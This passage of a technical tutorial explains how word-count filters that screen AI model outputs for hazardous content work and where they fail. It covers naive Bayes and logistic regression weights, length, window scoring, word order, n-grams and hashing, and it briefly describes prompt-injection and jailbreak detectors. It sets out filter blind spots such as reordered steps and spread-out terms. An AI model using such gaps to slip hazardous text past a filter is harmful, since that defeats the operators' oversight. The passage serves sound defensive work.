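If α is the same in both classes, the term seen once has a higher weight than the common term, however large α is. In the last column, α is proportional to the size of the class. An unseen term then gets a weight of zero, as it should, and the term seen once gets a much lower weight than the common term. *Naive Bayes for text classification with unbalanced classes* (2006) also recommends correcting the imaginary counts when one class is much larger than the other, and reports a significant improvement in AUROC.

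Another remedy is a minimum count, such as dropping every term that occurs in fewer than five labelled answers. This removes most typing errors and surnames, but it also removes rare hazardous terms, which an expert may have to put back by hand. The highest weights then tend to go to terms that only just passed the minimum. With add-one smoothing, a term in five hazardous answers and no harmless ones gets a weight of 6.38. If all five answers came from one prompt that the tester ran repeatedly, that weight is as unreliable as one based on a single answer.

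The builder can also divide each weight by its standard error, which measures how much the weight would vary from one sample of answers to another. For the version that includes absences, this ratio is about 20 for the common term and 4 for the term seen only once. The ratio is a good way to decide which terms to keep or send to an expert for checking. It is less suitable as a weight in the score because it depends on how many answers someone labeled.

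### Terms that occur together

The independence assumption causes a different error. Rennie and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together, but naive Bayes gives each a full weight, so one mention of San Francisco counts twice as much as one mention of Boston. If a document mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times, the program classifies it as a San Francisco document, because it counts six words for San Francisco and five for Boston.

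The same thing would happen with "circuit" and "breaker" in the electrical-repair filter. If each word is eight times as common in repair answers as in other answers, and the two always occur together, seeing both should multiply the odds by 8, but naive Bayes multiplies them by 64. AI models make this worse by repeating stock sentences. If a model tends to add the same ten-word warning to its hazardous answers, the filter adds ten weights for one piece of evidence, and does the same for harmless answers that contain the warning. The builder could treat "circuit breaker" as a single term, but few builders could list every group of words that tend to occur together.

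The accumulated error can be large. In the most extreme case Rennie and colleagues found, they trained naive Bayes to find news stories about barley. The proportion of such stories in the training set implied a b of −5.43, but the error rate was lowest with a b of −94.6. They thought the independence assumption was the likely cause. A naive Bayes score may still put answers in a useful order, but an operator should not read it as a probability.

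### Weights learned by logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the same sum but finds all the weights together. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, explain, it converts the score to a probability with

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x)))

so that the score is the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%. The assumption is that each term changes the log-odds by a fixed amount for every unit of f. The terms do not have to be independent.

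Training looks for the weights that give the labelled answers' correct labels the highest probability. It starts with arbitrary weights, often all zero, and repeatedly adjusts each one in proportion to

Σ (y − P(x)) · f(nₜ(x))

where the sum runs over the labelled answers and y is 1 for a hazardous answer and 0 for a harmless one. The term y − P(x) is the filter's current error on the answer. This is how the method avoids double counting. "Circuit" and "breaker" rise together at first, and as they do, the errors on repair answers shrink. Both weights stop rising when their sum is about right, whereas naive Bayes calculates each weight as if the other did not exist. O'Connor (2020), in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, a set of lecture slides, concludes that with this method it is better to "throw in lots of features".

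With thousands of terms and few hazardous answers, however, the program can fit the labelled set perfectly by giving huge weights to accidental words. A term that occurs in just one hazardous answer would have a weight that grows without limit. Regularisation prevents this by penalising large weights. The program minimises

−Σ ln P(correct label) + λ Σₜ wₜ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect on rare terms follows from the formula. If f records presence, a term found in a single hazardous answer can never get a weight above 1/(2λ), while the limit for a term found in 40 hazardous answers is 40 times as high. One sighting can therefore no longer outrank forty just because the harmless count is zero. The builder chooses λ by trying several values on labelled answers that the program did not train on.

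This penalty also spreads weight evenly over terms that occur together. If "circuit" and "breaker" need a combined weight of 4, giving each 2 adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the penalty, while giving one of them all 4 adds 4² = 16. A common alternative penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, which sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves a shorter list for people to inspect. But it may keep "breaker" and drop "circuit", and the filter would then miss an answer that used only "circuit".

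Joint training makes individual weights harder to interpret. A low weight for "circuit" might mean that the word is weak evidence, or that the weight for "breaker" already covers the same evidence. For the same reason, an operator who removes a term should retrain the filter to adjust the other weights.

Naive Bayes remains an option when labels are scarce. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found that logistic regression makes fewer errors once it has enough training data, but that naive Bayes may need much less data to approach its best error rate, which is higher than logistic regression's. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, ran further experiments and questioned how reliable that pattern is. Naive Bayes and logistic regression both train quickly, so a builder with a few hundred labelled answers can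 try both.

### Long answers

If a filter uses a short list of terms with positive weights, long harmless answers tend to score higher than short ones, because an answer of 1,000 words has more chances to include a listed term than an answer of 50. If the filter weights the whole vocabulary, long harmless answers can instead score lower, because most ordinary words are slightly more common in harmless answers and their small negative weights add up.

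The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides the counts by the number of words, or by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Rennie and colleagues found the second version the most useful of their three adjustments. But they applied it only to the training documents, to stop a few long ones from dominating the weights, and left the counts in new documents unchanged. Their result therefore supports normalising the training set, but does not show that a filter should normalise the answer it is checking.

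A filter that scores the share of flagged terms in a whole answer can miss a short hazardous passage. Suppose a 1,000-word answer contains five flagged terms, all in one 50-word passage. They make up 10% of the passage but only 0.5% of the answer. The filter would score the answer about the same as an essay that uses such terms in passing, even though a reader could copy out the passage and use it.

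BM25 only partly normalises for length. Robertson explains that a document can be long because its author is wordy, in which case the counts should shrink in proportion, or because it covers several topics, in which case they should not. BM25 multiplies the k in the denominator of its formula by (1 − c) + c · (length / average length), where c lies between 0 and 1. For a term that occurs five times in an answer four times the average length, f falls from 1.77 with c = 0 to 1.38 with c = 0.5 and 1.12 with c = 1, again using k = 1.2. This reduces the problem, but the filter still gives five mentions in one passage the same score as five scattered over the whole answer.

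Naive Bayes with raw counts does not divide by length, but it assumes that hazardous and harmless texts are equally long on average. Eyheramendy, Lewis and Madigan (2003), in *On the Naive Bayes Model for Text Categorization*, found that dropping this assumption generally made no difference to performance. Using raw counts does not solve the problem of the hidden passage, because the rest of the answer can still outweigh it. If the five terms have weights of 4 each, the other 995 words average −0.02, and b is −4.61, the answer scores −4.61 + 20 − 19.9 = −4.51, almost the same as an empty answer. The 50-word passage by itself scores −4.61 + 20 − 0.9 = 14.49.

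### Scoring an answer in windows

To catch such passages, the filter can score short stretches of the answer separately and use the highest result:

s_max(x) = max(s(x₁), s(x₂), …, s(xₘ))

Here x₁ to xₘ are windows of, say, 50 words, each starting 25 words after the one before, so a 1,000-word answer has 39 windows. They overlap so that the filter does not cut a passage in half at a boundary. Any passage of up to 26 words fits inside at least one window, and a 50-word passage always has at least 38 of its words in the same window.

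Scoring windows separately causes more false alarms, since each window is another chance to exceed the threshold by accident. Suppose that a harmless window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. If the windows were independent, a harmless 1,000-word answer would have a 3.8% chance (1 − 0.999³⁹) of causing a false alarm, and a 5,000-word answer, with 199 windows, would have an 18% chance. Neighbouring windows share half their words, so the real figures would be somewhat lower, but long answers would still cause a disproportionate share of the false alarms. The operator can set a higher threshold for windows than for whole answers, but the filter would then miss some hazardous passages.

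Windows also miss evidence that is spread out. If the same five terms occur at even intervals through the 1,000 words, no window contains more than one of them. A whole-answer score from a short list of positive weights still adds up all five. A filter can compute both scores and flag an answer if either is too high, but it then raises the false alarms of both.

The weights may need retraining too, since b and the typical counts differ between a 50-word window and a full answer. People usually label whole answers, and if a program copies the label "hazardous" to every window of an answer, many windows with that label will contain only greetings or background. Having someone mark the hazardous passage itself is better, although it takes longer.

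Scoring text in windows works well when users read an answer as the model writes it. The filter can score the first window after 50 words, then a new one every 25 words, so it can stop the answer soon after a concentrated hazardous passage.

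## What is lost when word order is discarded

A filter that counts single words gives an answer the same score whatever order its words are in. The choices described in the previous section, such as damping the counts or learning the weights, change the score but cannot make it depend on word order.

### Why the score cannot change

Write an answer as a sequence of m words, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₘ). The count of a term t is

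nₜ(x) = Σᵢ 1[xᵢ = t]

where the sum runs over all m positions, and 1[xᵢ = t] is 1 if the word in position i is t and 0 if it is not. Rearranging the words only rearranges the ones and zeros in this sum, so the total stays the same. This is true for every term, so if y is any reordering of x, the two answers have identical rows in the document-term matrix. The filter calculates its score from that row alone, which means that s(x) = g(n(x)) for some function g. Since n(y) = n(x), it follows that s(y) = s(x).

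The proof holds for any g, including a weighted sum, a tf-idf formula or a large neural network that takes the counts as its input. More training data would change g but not the rows. If the training set contains x labelled harmless and y labelled hazardous, the program receives the same row with opposite labels and cannot learn to tell the two apart. A filter has to treat all answers with the same row alike, so if 70% of them are harmless, it will be wrong about at least 30% of them.

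Scoring an answer in windows makes a bag-of-words filter partly sensitive to word order, because moving a sentence from one window to another changes the word counts in both. Order within a single window still has no effect. Counting bigrams also makes the filter partly sensitive to order.

### The power and the panel

Answer A from the first section was "turn off the power then open the panel". Swapping its two halves gives "open the panel then turn off the power". The first is sound advice, but anyone who follows the second will open the panel while the power is on. Both versions contain the same words the same number of times, so the electrical-repair filter gives both a score of 3, and no threshold or set of weights would separate them.

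An answer of m words, in which each distinct word t occurs nₜ times, has m! / Πₜ nₜ! distinct orderings. These eight words, with "the" occurring twice, have 8!/2! = 20,160. If all orderings are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂(20,160) = 14.3 bits of information, or about 14 yes-or-no questions. That is the most the filter can lose by discarding the order. The real loss is smaller because most orderings are nonsense, such as "the the off panel turn then power open". Choosing between the two sensible versions above takes only one bit, but the reader's safety depends on that choice.

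A bag-of-words filter ignores word order, so reordering a hazardous answer cannot lower its score. This is a small advantage, but reordering can also turn a harmless answer into a hazardous one without changing its score. If a test set consists entirely of pairs of answers with the same words, one hazardous and one harmless, the filter's recall will equal its false-positive rate at any threshold, and its AUROC will be exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

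### Four kinds of meaning that depend on order

Word counts lose the order of steps, who does what to whom, what a negation applies to, and whether a passage instructs, warns or reports. Two texts that differ in these ways can have identical counts, or counts that differ only in function words such as "not", "by" and "before".

| What is lost | Equal counts | Only function words differ |
|---|---|---|
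| Order of steps | "turn off the power then open the panel" / "open the panel then turn off the power" | "turn off the power before you open the panel" / "turn off the power after you open the panel" |
| Who does what to whom | "the dog chased the cat" / "the cat chased the dog" | "the dog chased the cat" / "the dog was chased by the cat" |
| What a negation applies to | "safe, not dangerous" / "dangerous, not safe" | "the panel is safe" / "the panel is not safe" |
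| Instruction, warning or report | "never mind the wires, open the panel" / "never open the panel, mind the wires" | "open the panel" / "they did open the panel" |

The proof covers every pair in the middle column if the tokeniser drops punctuation, as scikit-learn's does by default. It does not cover the right-hand column, because "before" and "after" are separate features. Removing these words as stop words would make those pairs identical too.

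Even a filter that keeps function words may be unable to use them properly. Take the four texts "the panel is safe", "the panel is not safe", "the panel is dangerous" and "the panel is not dangerous", and suppose the operator wants to flag the second and third. If c is the contribution of the shared words and the starting value, and θ is the threshold, the weights have to satisfy four conditions:

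- not safe: c + w(not) + w(safe) ≥ θ
- dangerous: c + w(dangerous) ≥ θ
- safe: c + w(safe) < θ
- not dangerous: c + w(not) + w(dangerous) < θ

Adding the first two conditions gives 2c + w(not) + w(safe) + w(dangerous) ≥ 2θ. Adding the last two shows that the same sum must be less than 2θ, so no set of weights can satisfy all four. A linear filter adds the same amount for "not" whatever word it applies to, so a weight that makes "not dangerous" look safer than "dangerous" also makes "not safe" look safer than "safe".

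A nonlinear classifier can classify these four texts correctly, since their word counts all differ. For example, it could flag a text that contains exactly one of "not" and "dangerous". That rule fails when a text contains both "safe" and "dangerous", or when it has several clauses. "Do not open the panel, turn off the power" and "do not turn off the power, open the panel" have the same word counts, but only the first is good advice.

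People can often guess who does what to whom without word order. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took verbs with their subjects and objects from ordinary English sentences, removed the order, and asked people which noun performed the action. Participants were right about 89% of the time. Given "chewed", "bone" and "dog", for instance, people can infer that the dog did the chewing. Pronouns such as "him" give further clues, and the researchers estimate that with pronouns included, word order is redundant in about 95% of such sentences. A filter that removes pronouns as stop words loses those clues.

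The guesses were less reliable when both nouns were people or animals, because either one could often be the actor, as in "Ray helped Lu". Text about one person harming another has the same ambiguity, so the 89% average is probably too high for it.

Word counts can also make sentences with opposite meanings look more alike than sentences with the same meaning. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "the snake bites the tiger" and "a tiger is being bitten by a serpent", which mean the same but share only the word "tiger". Swapping the animals in the first sentence gives "the tiger bites the snake", which has the opposite meaning but the same word counts.

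The order of steps matters more for some kinds of answer than for others. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three AI models write out their reasoning on competition problems in mathematics and programming. They then shuffled all the words and had each model give a final answer based on its own shuffled reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

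| Model | Maths, original order | Maths, shuffled | Code, original order | Code, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 78 | 78 | 56 | under 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 91 | 62 | 50 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 89 | 90 | 63 | 27 |

The answer to each maths problem was a single whole number. The reasoning usually contained that number, and shuffling the words did not remove it. A program's steps, however, must be in the right order. Even the 31% for GPT-OSS overstates how much the shuffled text helped, because that model solved 22% of the programming problems without any reasoning to read. A bag of words can therefore preserve a fact such as a number or a name, but it preserves much less of a procedure. A word-counting filter gives the same score to working instructions and to a useless jumble of the same words.

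A few words at the beginning of a passage often determine whether it instructs, warns or reports. Adding the sentence "Here is what my grandfather used to say" before answer A would make it a report, but the electrical-repair filter would still score it 3 because none of the added words has a weight.

### Working out the order from the counts

Losing word order matters when an operator wants to block dangerous instructions but allow safe ones on the same subject. It doesn't matter if the filter only needs to recognise a topic. For example, an operator who wants to flag every answer about electrical repairs can accept the same score for both versions of the panel sentence, since both are about electrical repairs.

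Even when word order is discarded, the words themselves restrict the possible orders. *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families* (Montemurro and Zanette, 2011) estimated how much by comparing real texts, mostly literature, with shuffled versions. In English, the shuffled texts contained 9.1 bits of information per word and the originals 5.7. The difference of 3.4 bits is due to grammar and other regularities in how people arrange words. Roughly, each word added to a long text reduces the share of possible orderings that resemble real English by a factor of 2³·⁴, or about 10, but the number of such orderings still grows by a factor of 2⁵·⁷, or about 50. It should therefore be much easier for a program to recover the order of a short phrase than that of a long answer.

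A program can learn about word order without ordered text. In *Learning Bigrams from Unigrams*, Zhu, Goldberg and colleagues (2008) used documents stored only as word counts to estimate how likely each word was to follow another. Their method adds up the probabilities of every possible ordering of each bag, then looks for the word-pair probabilities that make the observed bags most likely. It learns general patterns, such as "San" coming before "Francisco", but these cannot show which of two equally natural orders an author used.

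In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) tried to recover the order of individual texts by using GPT-2, an early language model, to find the most probable arrangement of a bag of words. In one test, the model received 43 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the correct order, followed by seven in unknown order. It ranked the true order first out of 5,040 possibilities in 83% of cases. That figure is probably inflated, because the texts came from a re-creation of GPT-2's training data and the first 43 tokens gave the model useful context.

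The researchers also shuffled the sentences in several standard language tests, rebuilt them with GPT-2, and passed them to classifiers they had trained on normal text. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on two of the tests.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Rebuilt order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a film review is favourable | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |

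Rebuilding the order recovered about half of the lost accuracy in the first task and about three quarters in the second. Whitammer and colleagues concluded that word order adds surprisingly little to what the bag already contains. The classifiers needed words in a sensible order because they had trained on ordered text, but a program could usually work out a good enough order.

Human judges compared rebuilt Wikipedia sentences with the originals. They rated more than half of those with fewer than 20 words as similar or identical in meaning, but the share dropped sharply for longer ones. One original sentence described an essay in which Mao Zedong built on the ideas of Marx and Lenin. The rebuilt sentence was fluent and used exactly the same words, but it said that Marx and Lenin built on the ideas of Mao, who was born ten years after Marx died.

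The proof also applies to rebuilding, because rebuilding starts from the counts. If a program rebuilds the same most probable sentence from both versions of the panel example, the classifier will give both the same verdict. The approach works when one arrangement is much more plausible than the rest and the author used it, but a dangerous instruction may well be a less common arrangement. Most repair manuals tell the reader to turn off the power first, so a language model would tend to rebuild the safe version even when the answer contained the dangerous one.

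### Sentence pairs with the same words

Many datasets contain too few of these difficult cases to expose the weakness. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) examined 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora and found only about 1,000 in which both questions contained the same words the same number of times. In 80% of those pairs, the questions had the same meaning, so a program that assumed this from the matching word counts would usually have been right.

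"PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" built a harder test of paraphrase detection by swapping words in real sentences, so that "flights from New York to Florida" became "flights from Florida to New York". A language model filtered out swaps that did not read naturally, and only about 3% of the original sentences produced a usable result. When people compared those results with the originals, they judged that the meaning had changed in 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs.

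Zhang and colleagues then added paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back. The finished collection had 108,463 pairs. They used the Quora part to compare how well several programs could decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. The programs included a simple word-count method and BERT, a neural language model that reads each word in context.

| Program | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs | PAWS pairs, after training on similar ones |
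|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Both programs did badly at first because they tended to treat sentences with the same words as paraphrases, and only about 31% of these pairs were paraphrases. BERT learned to tell which pairs were paraphrases from about 12,000 training examples. The word-count method learned almost nothing, although it used bigrams as well as single words.

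A neural network that can read word order may not use it. In *Out of Order* (2020), Pham, Bui and colleagues shuffled the words of one sentence in each test example and gave the result to classifiers based on BERT and two related models. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence was grammatical, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. Swapping two nouns, which often changes a sentence's meaning but keeps it grammatical, left 86% to 98% of the correct predictions on the other five tasks unchanged. One reason may be that these tasks seldom required word order, as the findings of Whitammer and colleagues suggest. A classifier trained on hazardous and harmless answers could also learn to ignore word order if vocabulary was enough to separate most of the examples.

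Newer models can lose word order when they turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The simplest kind of embedding gives each word t a fixed list of numbers vₜ and averages the lists over the whole text:

e(x) = (1/m) Σₜ nₜ(x) · vₜ

This formula uses only the counts, so the proof applies to it and to any classifier that takes e(x) as its input. More advanced models adjust each word's embedding to its context. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared fixed and context-dependent word embeddings using the language model T5, measuring how similar a text's embedding remained after shuffling, with 1 meaning no change. With fixed embeddings, the similarity stayed near 0.90 whether blocks of eight words or individual words were shuffled. With context-dependent embeddings, it fell from 0.91 for blocks of eight to 0.73 for individual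 words.

A model can be sensitive to word order and still fail to tell two meanings apart. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested 19 public embedding models on sentence pairs from a multilingual version of PAWS, chosen so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases shared equally many words. On the English pairs, typical models had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Deng also had language models read both sentences together and applied a simple classifier to their internal activity, which reached about 0.90 to 0.96 for most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. Training three of the embedding models on PAWS examples raised their AUROC to between 0.87 and 0.93 but made them worse at other sentence comparisons.

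These figures show that replacing word counts with an off-the-shelf embedding may not recover distinctions that depend on word order. They do not measure how often an output filter would make mistakes, because a filter judges one answer at a time, with no second sentence to compare it with.

Negation causes similar difficulties. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested search methods on six document collections after adding passages in which a language model had negated important facts. One measure was how well the top 20 results covered the facts a searcher needed. The change in this score ranged from +0.02 to −0.15 for BM25, which ranks documents by word counts, and from 0 to −0.27 for two current embedding models. Both embedding models did worse than BM25 on every collection by this measure.

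## Adding phrases to single words

A filter can capture some word order by counting short runs of adjacent words as well as single words. Each phrase gets its own column in the document-term matrix and its own weight. An answer of m words contains only m − 1 bigrams (two-word runs) and m − 2 trigrams (three-word runs), so scoring stays fast.

### What bigrams add

Adding bigrams lets a filter correctly classify the four panel sentences in the previous section, which no set of single-word weights could do. One solution gives "dangerous" and "not safe" a weight of 2, "not dangerous" a weight of −2, and every other word and bigram 0, with a threshold of 1. "The panel is not safe" and "the panel is dangerous" then score 2, while "the panel is safe" and "the panel is not dangerous" score 0. But a bigram only matches adjacent words, so "the panel is not entirely safe" scores 0 and passes.

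Bigrams help less with the order of steps. "Turn off the power then open the panel" and "open the panel then turn off the power" have seven bigrams each and share five of them. They differ only in the two bigrams containing "then", which are "power then" and "then open" in the safe version and "panel then" and "then turn" in the dangerous one.

Those four bigrams are weak evidence. "Then turn" is common in harmless text such as driving directions, so its learned weight would probably be near zero. "Panel then" is more specific, but few training answers would contain it, so a minimum count of five might well delete its column. If the filter has no column for any of the four, the two sentences have identical rows again.

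Bigram filters can miss the order of steps when the same word joins every step. For example, "stop then turn off the power then open the panel then wait" and "stop then open the panel then turn off the power then wait" contain the same 11 bigrams, so no bigram filter can tell them apart. A trigram filter can, because only the second contains "panel then turn".

In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin give figures for how much word order short phrases can capture. They trained simple models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal to predict the next word. Without any context, the prediction was as uncertain as a choice among 962 equally likely words. Knowing the previous word reduced this to 170, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 109. The first neighbour therefore removes 2.5 bits of uncertainty per word, and the second only another 0.6. Bigrams already capture most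 of the word-order information in trigrams, at least in newspaper text.

### Harmless changes of order

"Turn off the power" and "turn the power off" mean the same thing and contain the same four words, but they share only one of their three bigrams, "the power". If a filter has learned a high weight for "turn off" and "power off" was rare in its training data, it will score the two sentences differently.

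Reordering the words in a text changes its phrases but not its single words, whether or not the meaning changes. The table shows how many terms the two versions of each pair share. In these examples, the reordering that keeps the meaning changes the bigrams more than the one that alters it.

| Terms counted | Power and panel, steps swapped | "Turn off the power" / "turn the power off" |
|---|---|---|
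| Single words | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Bigrams | 5 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| Trigrams | 3 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Ordered pairs up to three words apart | 11 of 18 | 4 of 6 |

### Gapped phrases

The last row of the table counts gapped phrases, which are pairs of words that occur in a given order within a set distance. For words u and v and a maximum distance d, the count is

n₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎(x) = Σᵢ Σₖ 1[xᵢ = u and xᵢ₊ₖ = v]

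where k runs from 1 to d. With d = 1, this is an ordinary bigram count. With d = 3, "turn … off" occurs in both "turn off the power" and "turn the power off", and "not … safe" also catches "not entirely safe".

Gapped phrases can also capture the order of steps without depending on the exact words that connect them. "Open … off" with d = 6 matches "open the panel then turn off the power" and "open the panel then switch off the power", but not the safe version, in which "off" comes first. However, it also matches the safe instruction "open the panel once power is off" and the unrelated "open the window then turn off the lamp". A wider gap catches more rewordings but also produces more false matches. It also adds terms, since a 1,000-word answer has 999 bigrams but 5,979 ordered pairs of words up to six apart.

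Builders can avoid this growth by writing a few gapped phrases by hand. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, did so for prompt injection, in which text given to an AI model is meant to override its operator's instructions. One of their rules applies when wording that imitates a system message appears within 140 characters of a verb such as "ignore", in either order. A match adds 2.6 to the score, on top of the separate weights for the two signs. Another rule disregards phrases such as "step by step" unless the prompt also contains more specific signs of an attack. Akinrele and Gowda applied these rules to prompts, not to model outputs.

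### The cost in data

A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million bigrams (20,000²) and 8 trillion trigrams. Most never occur, because they are ungrammatical or pointless, but many sensible ones are also missing from any training set. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a collection that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers". Shakespeare's works have 884,647 words and a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million bigrams. Even if Shakespeare had never repeated a bigram, his works would contain only about 0.1% of them.

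A labelled set of hazardous answers is likely to be even smaller. Each phrase in it occurs less often than its individual words, so the phrase's weight is less reliable.

Longer phrases usually gain precision and lose recall. Every answer that contains "circuit breaker" also contains "breaker", so a blocklist that replaces the word with the phrase can only flag the same answers or fewer. Suppose 20 answers in a collection are about electrical repairs, and some others mention an ice-breaker at a party. With made-up counts, the trade-off might look like this:

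| Blocklist entry | Repair answers flagged | Other answers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breaker | 18 | 12 | 60% | 90% |
| circuit breaker | 12 | 1 | 92% | 60% |
| reset the circuit breaker | 3 | 0 | 100% | 15% |

Replacing a single word with a phrase does not always raise precision. If the phrase is as common in harmless answers as in hazardous ones, the filter catches fewer hazardous answers and is no more precise.

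A weighted filter can keep the single words when it adds phrases, so the words in an unfamiliar phrase still count toward the score. But with logistic regression, adding phrases changes the words' weights. In the earlier example, "circuit" and "breaker" had a weight of 2 each. Once the program adds "circuit breaker" as a third term, each of the three gets 1.33, and an answer that contains only "breaker" scores 1.33 instead of 2. Naive Bayes instead counts the same evidence a third time, so it multiplies the odds by 512 rather than 64.

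### Character n-grams

A character n-gram is a run of n adjacent characters. If spaces are written as underscores, "color" has five character trigrams: "_co", "col", "olo", "lor" and "or_". "Colour" has six and shares the first three, so a filter trained on only one spelling still gives the other spelling part of the score. "Repair" and "repairs" also share trigrams, so the filter can connect them without a stemmer.

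Character n-grams can also keep the digits and punctuation that a word tokeniser drops. "1-propanol" and "2-propanol" each have ten character trigrams and differ in two, whereas the default word splitting turned both into "propanol". Scarce training data is also less of a problem, because 26 letters and a space allow only 19,683 trigrams, and even a modest training set covers most of those in common use.

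The fragments are often ambiguous, though. Half of the trigrams in "repair" also occur in "despair". Longer fragments are more specific but rarer, as with word phrases.

According to *Oldies but Goldies* (2025), a study of Romanian authorship, character n-grams tolerate occasional errors because they rely on frequent, recurring patterns. This works for authorship because the evidence is spread through the whole text. In a hazardous answer, the evidence may be a single rare name, and a typing error in that name would change several of the few n-grams that reveal the hazard.

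Character n-grams capture little about word order. If a program builds them only within words, as many do, the word counts determine every n-gram count, so the order-invariance proof still applies. If they cross spaces, they capture a little of what a word bigram does. For example, "r_th" occurs where "power" is followed by "then".

Short runs of characters also capture habits of style. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) used runs of two to four characters to identify which AI system had written a response, partly because they record punctuation, list markers and capital letters as well as words. A hazard filter that uses them could therefore treat one model's formatting as a sign of danger, just as it can with phrases that model often uses.

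### Storing many terms

Feature hashing lets a filter use millions of phrases without storing a list of them. A hash function gives any string a fixed slot number between 1 and m, and the filter keeps one weight per slot. To score an answer, the filter hashes each term, adds the term's count to its slot, then multiplies each slot's total by its weight. *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick* (2015) attributes the memory saving to storing no dictionary and fewer weights.

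The price is collisions, in which different terms land in the same slot and have to share a weight. If "panel then" and "lemon tart" collide, a recipe can look like a dangerous repair. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, reduced the harm by giving each term a second hash, ξ(t), which is either +1 or −1. The total in slot i is then

φᵢ(x) = Σ ξ(t) · nₜ(x)

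where the sum runs over the terms that hash to slot i. Colliding terms now push in opposite directions about half the time. Weinberger and colleagues proved that, averaged over the choice of hash functions, the errors in comparing two texts cancel out, and that their variance shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

One test of the method used 3.2 million e-mails containing 40 million distinct words. With 2²² slots, or about 4.2 million, nearly ten words shared each slot on average. The filter still caught as much spam as one with 67 million slots when both wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate mail, probably because most of the words were so rare that their collisions hardly mattered. At four bytes per weight, 2²² slots take about 17 megabytes, while a separate weight for each of 400 million bigrams would take 1.6 gigabytes.

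A collision can do more harm in a hazard filter, because the filter usually learns from far fewer examples and may depend on a few strong terms. Hashing also makes the filter's decisions harder to explain, since a slot's weight might come from any of the terms that share it. A builder can avoid both problems for the most important terms by giving them their own columns and hashing only the rest.

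### Settings in recent studies

Recent studies often include a tf-idf filter as a low-compute baseline for neural classifiers. Akinrele and Gowda added yes-or-no flags to theirs, such as one for references to system prompts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a similar baseline to check how much of its result vocabulary alone could explain. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of terms for detecting jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules.

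| Study | Text | Terms | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinrele and Gowda | Prompts | Single words and bigrams, plus hand-written flags | Up to 20,000 |
| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | Toxicity, jailbreak and sentiment datasets | Single words and bigrams | Up to 10,000 |
| Majhi and colleagues, words | Prompts | Single words and bigrams | About 15,000 |
| Majhi and colleagues, characters | Prompts | Runs of 3 to 5 characters | About 5,000 |
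| Majhi and colleagues, both | Prompts | Both of the above | About 20,000 |
| *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* | Model outputs | Runs of 2 to 4 characters | Up to 150,000 |

When the number of terms is limited, scikit-learn's standard setting keeps the most frequent ones, so a limit of 10,000 favours bigrams such as "of the" over "panel then". Words and bigrams count toward the same limit, so adding bigrams can displace a rare word that names a hazard, which the filter then ignores. A builder can prevent this by setting separate limits for words and bigrams.

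### Single words compared with phrases

In *Baselines and Bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) trained naive Bayes and a support vector machine on single words alone, and then on single words plus bigrams. Both algorithms produce a linear score. The table shows accuracy in percent on some of their tasks.

| Task | Naive Bayes, words | Naive Bayes, with bigrams | Support vector machine, words | Support vector machine, with bigrams |
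|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable or unfavourable: one-sentence film reviews | 77.9 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 77.7 |
| Favourable or unfavourable: full film reviews | 83.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 89.2 |
| Topic: atheism or religion | 85.0 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 83.7 |
| Topic: baseball or cryptography | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 97.7 |

Adding bigrams improved results on every test of opinion but had small and mixed effects on tests of topic. Wang and Manning's explanation is that some keywords identify a topic on their own, but judging an opinion often requires knowing which word modifies which. Adding trigrams made results slightly worse.

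*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern with fastText, a program that averages learned lists of numbers for words and phrases. Adding bigrams (pairs of adjacent words), which fastText hashes into 10 million slots, raised accuracy on all eight test collections. The gains ranged from 0.3 percentage points for sorting Yahoo questions by topic to 4.4 for predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Topic sorting gained more on a collection of Chinese news, where accuracy rose by 2.9 points.

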